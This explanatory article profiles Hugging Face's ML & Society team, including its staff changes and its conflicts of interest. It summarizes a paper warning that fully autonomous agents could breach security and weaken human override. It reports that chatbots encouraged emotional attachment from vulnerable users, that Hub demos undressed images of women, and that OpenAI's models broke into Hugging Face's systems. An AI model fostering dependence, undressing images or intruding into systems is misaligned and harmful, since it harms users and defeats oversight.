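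The organizers proposed three projects. The first would map the laws that American communities can use to challenge data centres or demand better terms from the companies building them. The second would look for legal ways for workers to oppose unsuitable AI tools, starting from complaints their representatives had made in the previous two years. The third would compare the industrial strategies of the United States and China. Applicants did not need deep technical knowledge, since the hosts could explain how the systems worked.

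The first two projects could work against the AI industry's interests. Few corporate lobbying departments would help communities find legal grounds for opposing data centres, which their industry depends on. The brief describes data centres as a strain on local water and energy, and says executives often use AI as an excuse to demand more work while investing less in staff. It links to an explainer on data centres from Luccioni's blog at Hugging Face.

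### Expertise and advocacy

Researchers who write a company's policy positions may know more than professional lobbyists, but they still work for a business with a stake in the outcome. Hugging Face benefits when developers can publish models freely, and its policy page says it champions "responsible openness". *Stronger Together* discloses that Hugging Face funded it, but it recommends tools that its authors had helped create and that the company promotes.

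The company replies that its policy work rests on research and experience running the Hub. That background is a good reason to listen to its staff on technical questions. The company also publishes its submissions, so outsiders can compare them with its research. Its researchers have sometimes taken positions that were awkward for the industry, including on fully autonomous agents.

Expertise does not remove a conflict of interest, because an expert can describe every fact correctly and still choose the facts that favour an employer. In September 2026 the chief executive, Delangue, argued that existing cyber laws were probably enough to govern AI, according to *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says We Doesn't Need* (Bolt, 2026). Policymakers also need independent evidence, particularly about the company's own conduct.

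Hugging Face lists "platform safeguards" among the work that informs its policy advice. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics reported that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing demos on the Hub would readily undress a picture of a clothed woman. In a wider review of nearly 500 demos, it found signs that 3% checked the images they produced, but none checked users' requests or uploads.

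Senator Maggie Hassan put these findings to Delangue in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a gap in some developers' safeguards, but said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried to do either, and what exactly had stopped it. The company's engineers are best able to answer, but they have an interest in the answer, so their account would be more convincing if outside researchers could test it.

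## Leadership, departures and place in the company, 2025 and 2026

Giada Pistilli and Sasha Luccioni, two of Hugging Face's best-known ethics researchers, had left the company by the time Senator Hassan wrote to Delangue on 30 July 2026. Nine months before the letter, they had written the ML & Society team's third-anniversary post with Yacine Jernite and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, according to Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs.

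### The team's account of itself

The post came out on 29 October 2025, alongside a new website for the team's work. Hugging Face sorted the team's 60 or more "research artifacts" into three themes: sustainability, people's agency, and economic and regulatory ecosystems. It did not define "artifact", so the total may count a short post the same as a long paper. *Machine Learning and Society at 🤗*, Hugging Face's preview of the website, split the third theme in two, with regulation under one heading and labour, monopolies and patterns of use under another.

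The post also set out four working principles. The first, "Start from the AI we see", means choosing research questions from what people do on the Hub. In a post on Hugging Face, Avijit Ghosh announced one such study, written with Jernite and Irene Solaiman, which examined 1.8 million models to see what the site's users were building. This approach includes small laboratories and hobbyists that a study of the leading chatbots would miss, but the Hub provides little information about the best models of companies that keep them private.

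The second principle is to balance technical knowledge with other kinds of expertise. For example, Hugging Face has run legal hackathons with New York University's law school and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Participants focus on how existing laws and rights apply to new technology, which calls more for legal than engineering expertise. The 2024 event compared European and American regulation of particular fields.

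The third principle is "truly" open science, which outsiders can adapt as well as check. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite built INTIMA, a test of how chatbots respond when people treat them as companions. It sends a model messages from emotionally vulnerable users and checks whether the replies encourage attachment or set boundaries. Kaffee (2025) reported in August that the models they tested, including Claude, leaned much more towards encouraging attachment. OpenAI's GPT-5 set fewer boundaries than its older o3 when users shared personal struggles. Other researchers can test later models with the same messages, or dispute where a healthy boundary lies.

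The last principle is to look at a problem through several "lenses", such as ethics, regulation and design, without treating them as interchangeable. Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin treated consent as a question of philosophy and law in their 2025 chapter. That October, Kaffee and Margaret Mitchell treated it as a design problem and built the Voice Consent Gate, an exploratory prototype for building consent into voice-cloning software. Such a gate might stop someone from copying a voice without permission, but it would not help the singer in the chapter, who has already agreed.

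### The paper against fully autonomous agents

Members of the team also took positions under their own names. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) was the most forceful of these. Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli had written the January newsletter on agents, and a month later they turned the same argument into this full paper. They thanked Trevelin for significant contributions, along with Aymeric Roucher, whose earlier post had supplied their scale of autonomy.

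The five levels divide the decisions between the model and people as follows:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several set paths to follow | How each step works |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | What the tools can do |
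| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running |

To assess the benefits and risks at each level, the four researchers collected claims about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They identified 14 values in these claims, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and considered how greater autonomy would affect each one.

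Some problems occur at every level of autonomy because they come from the underlying language model, which may produce falsehoods or repeat biases. Autonomy can make these problems worse, because an agent may act on a mistake and base further steps on it, while a simple chatbot would just give a bad answer. Mitchell and colleagues found that more autonomy can increase both benefits and risks for assistance and efficiency, but mainly increases risks for privacy, safety and security.

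The clearest reason for drawing the line at the fifth level is security. Up to the fourth level, developers control what code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can create a breach its developers didn't anticipate. People may also stop checking a system that is usually right, which makes its rare errors more dangerous.

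Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep that chance to say no.

They also considered the case for full autonomy. Some supporters think it would help scientists understand human intelligence, or make up for human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-like abilities, would help end hunger or climate change, and expect such a system to be fully autonomous. The researchers replied that people should keep some control even over a system like that. This would limit how independently the system acts but leave open how capable it can be.

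The weak point in the paper by Mitchell and colleagues is its definition of fully autonomous agents. The introduction describes them as able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top level. A programming assistant that writes a short script and tests it in a sealed environment fits the table's definition but arguably not the introduction's. A ban based on the table would therefore cover many ordinary programming tools. If the ban followed the introduction instead, its scope would depend on how well the constraints hold.

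The researchers did not measure how often agents at different levels of autonomy cause harm, so their evidence is stronger for the claim that risk tends to rise with autonomy than for their conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit". Their practical proposals do not depend on that conclusion. They recommend a shared set of autonomy levels, reliable ways for people to override an agent, and methods of checking that it stays within its limits.

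### Newer researchers

Ghosh and Kaffee both combine research with policy. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, has a biography of Avijit Ghosh that lists him as an applied policy researcher in the ML & Society team, with a second post at the University of Connecticut. His Hugging Face profile gives his title as Lead Technical AI Policy Researcher. Neither page is dated, but the profile probably shows the later job.

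Kaffee is a computer scientist who has worked on using AI to support online communities such as Wikipedia. In 2025 she was the company's EU Policy Lead and an applied researcher, according to *Dr. Lucie-Aimée Kaffee*, her speaker page at OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology.

Hugging Face has also hired Ian Reynolds as AI Policy Manager. Stanford FSI's page *Ian Reynolds* lists a doctorate in international relations and a fellowship at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a security and foreign policy think tank. Reynolds works on digital security, AI and conflict, and how far countries can control their own AI. No public source places Reynolds in ML & Society.

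All three have "policy" in their job titles, whereas Pistilli's title was Principal Ethicist and Luccioni's was AI and climate lead. After those two left, the publicly named staff leaned more towards policy than in 2022. A few job titles are too little evidence to tell whether the research has also moved towards policy.

### Pistilli and Luccioni leave

Pistilli writes on her website that she spent "nearly four years" at Hugging Face and is now on the science team of Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. She had joined in May 2022, and her Hub profile still listed her as Principal Ethicist five days after the anniversary post, in early November 2025. She therefore left after that, most likely in the first months of 2026.

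She gives no reason for the move. At Mistral she works on how models behave and how to align them with different cultures and languages, which is close to her earlier research. The main difference is that Mistral trains its own large models, so it decides how they behave before anyone uploads them.

On 13 May 2026, Hemmadi (2026) reported in The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that Luccioni had "recently left" Hugging Face and was starting a firm with Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly head of AI sustainability at the software company Salesforce. The firm, Sustainable AI Group, is in Montreal, with Gamazaychikov as chief executive and Luccioni as chief scientific officer.

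BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture* reports that Luccioni and Gamazaychikov left their jobs to start the firm, which aims to help businesses reconcile growing use of AI with their environmental goals. Gamazaychikov told Hemmadi that the industry was "obviously on an unsustainable trajectory". The title of Goldman's (2026) interview, *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, states their concern more broadly. These reasons for founding a company don't show that Luccioni was unhappy with Hugging Face.

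She and Gamazaychikov had worked together on AI Energy Score, which compares the energy efficiency of different models. According to Trellis' *Former Salesforce sustainability exec starts AI consulting practice*, the new firm will serve sustainability staff who struggle to measure AI's effect on energy and water. The firm has since partnered with Mila, a non-profit AI research institute in Quebec. Much of the expertise behind Hugging Face's climate research has thus moved to a separate business.

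Hugging Face has not publicly named anyone to take over the climate work. Mitchell's Hub profile lists the AI Energy Score group, but that shows only that she joined it at some point.

The company also has not named a new head of content policy, a gap that matters more for the Hub's daily operation. The findings that prompted Hassan's letter included an experiment from AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*. Researchers set up their own image-editing demos on the Hub, without advertising them for sexual use, and recorded what people asked for. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualize someone. Nearly all the targets were women, and almost 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor.

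Transformer had reported on similar abuse in July 2025, when Pistilli was still at the company, so these results can't be blamed on her departure. Her exit does make it harder to tell who should fix the problem. In the letter published by the Joint Economic Committee, Hassan addressed all her questions to Delangue, the chief executive. She asked how many harmful demos the company had found and removed, and how a victim could report one, and she wanted answers by 20 August.

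### Who remains in charge

Mitchell, Jernite and Solaiman still appear to lead the company's work on ethics, research and policy respectively. The evidence is strongest for Mitchell. The organizers of a 2026 conference on recommender systems, which choose what people see online, billed her as Hugging Face's Chief Ethics Scientist. According to its summary, her talk there, *Curating Minds*, would examine how the designers of these systems might widen people's knowledge without making their views more alike.

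The ACLU's undated author page lists Jernite as Head of Machine Learning and Society. The latest evidence that Solaiman is chief policy officer is her Hub profile from May 2026. There is no public sign that either had left by December 2026, but neither page is recent enough to rule out a departure.

### The team's place in the company

No public source, including company directories, says whom Jernite's team reports to or whether Mitchell and Solaiman report directly to Delangue. Komo's *Who are Hugging Face's decision-makers?* calls the organization flat and names the three founders as its main decision-makers, which would fit a short chain of command, but Komo is a weak source and does not mention the ethics team.

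Solaiman's and Ghosh's Hub profiles both list three relevant groups: Society & Ethics, the ML & Society Team and the Policy Team. Mitchell's lists the first two. Hub groups don't necessarily correspond to formal teams (Ghosh also belongs to "Mighty Morphin Power Rangers" and "dummy chips org"), and shared membership doesn't show who manages whom.

The team's size and budget are not public. Four people wrote the anniversary post, but other researchers contributed to the work it describes, and some contributors may belong to other departments. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Hugging Face replaced the people who left or let the team shrink.

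There is also no public evidence that the team can stop a release. In 2025 Mitchell described her role as advice and research. Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's work, so the power to remove models and demos from the Hub would matter more than a veto over its own products. The content policy allows removal but does not specify whether an ethics researcher could insist on it against a founder's wishes.

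### A larger company, possibly with a new owner

Hugging Face has grown well beyond the roughly 60 people it had when Mitchell joined in 2021, though estimates of its size differ widely. One estimate is 250 employees in 2025. Komo, citing the business database Tracxn, gives about 700 in April 2026. The gap more likely comes from different ways of counting than from very rapid growth.

In July 2025 Transformer described Hugging Face as worth over $4.5 billion, with Google, Amazon and Nvidia among its investors. In August 2026 the company was reportedly exploring a sale at $13 billion, and by some accounts it agreed that month to be acquired by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors.

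Delangue has remained the company's main public voice on regulation. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, he argued that existing cyber law was probably enough. Mitchell, Jernite and Solaiman do not appear to have played a prominent public role in the response, so it is unclear whether they agree with him.

A sale to Nvidia would give the researchers a sharper conflict of interest than any they have faced. The topics on the team's website include the energy costs of AI, and power and monopolies. Both bear directly on Nvidia's business, and the researchers would be studying them as employees of a company Nvidia owned.
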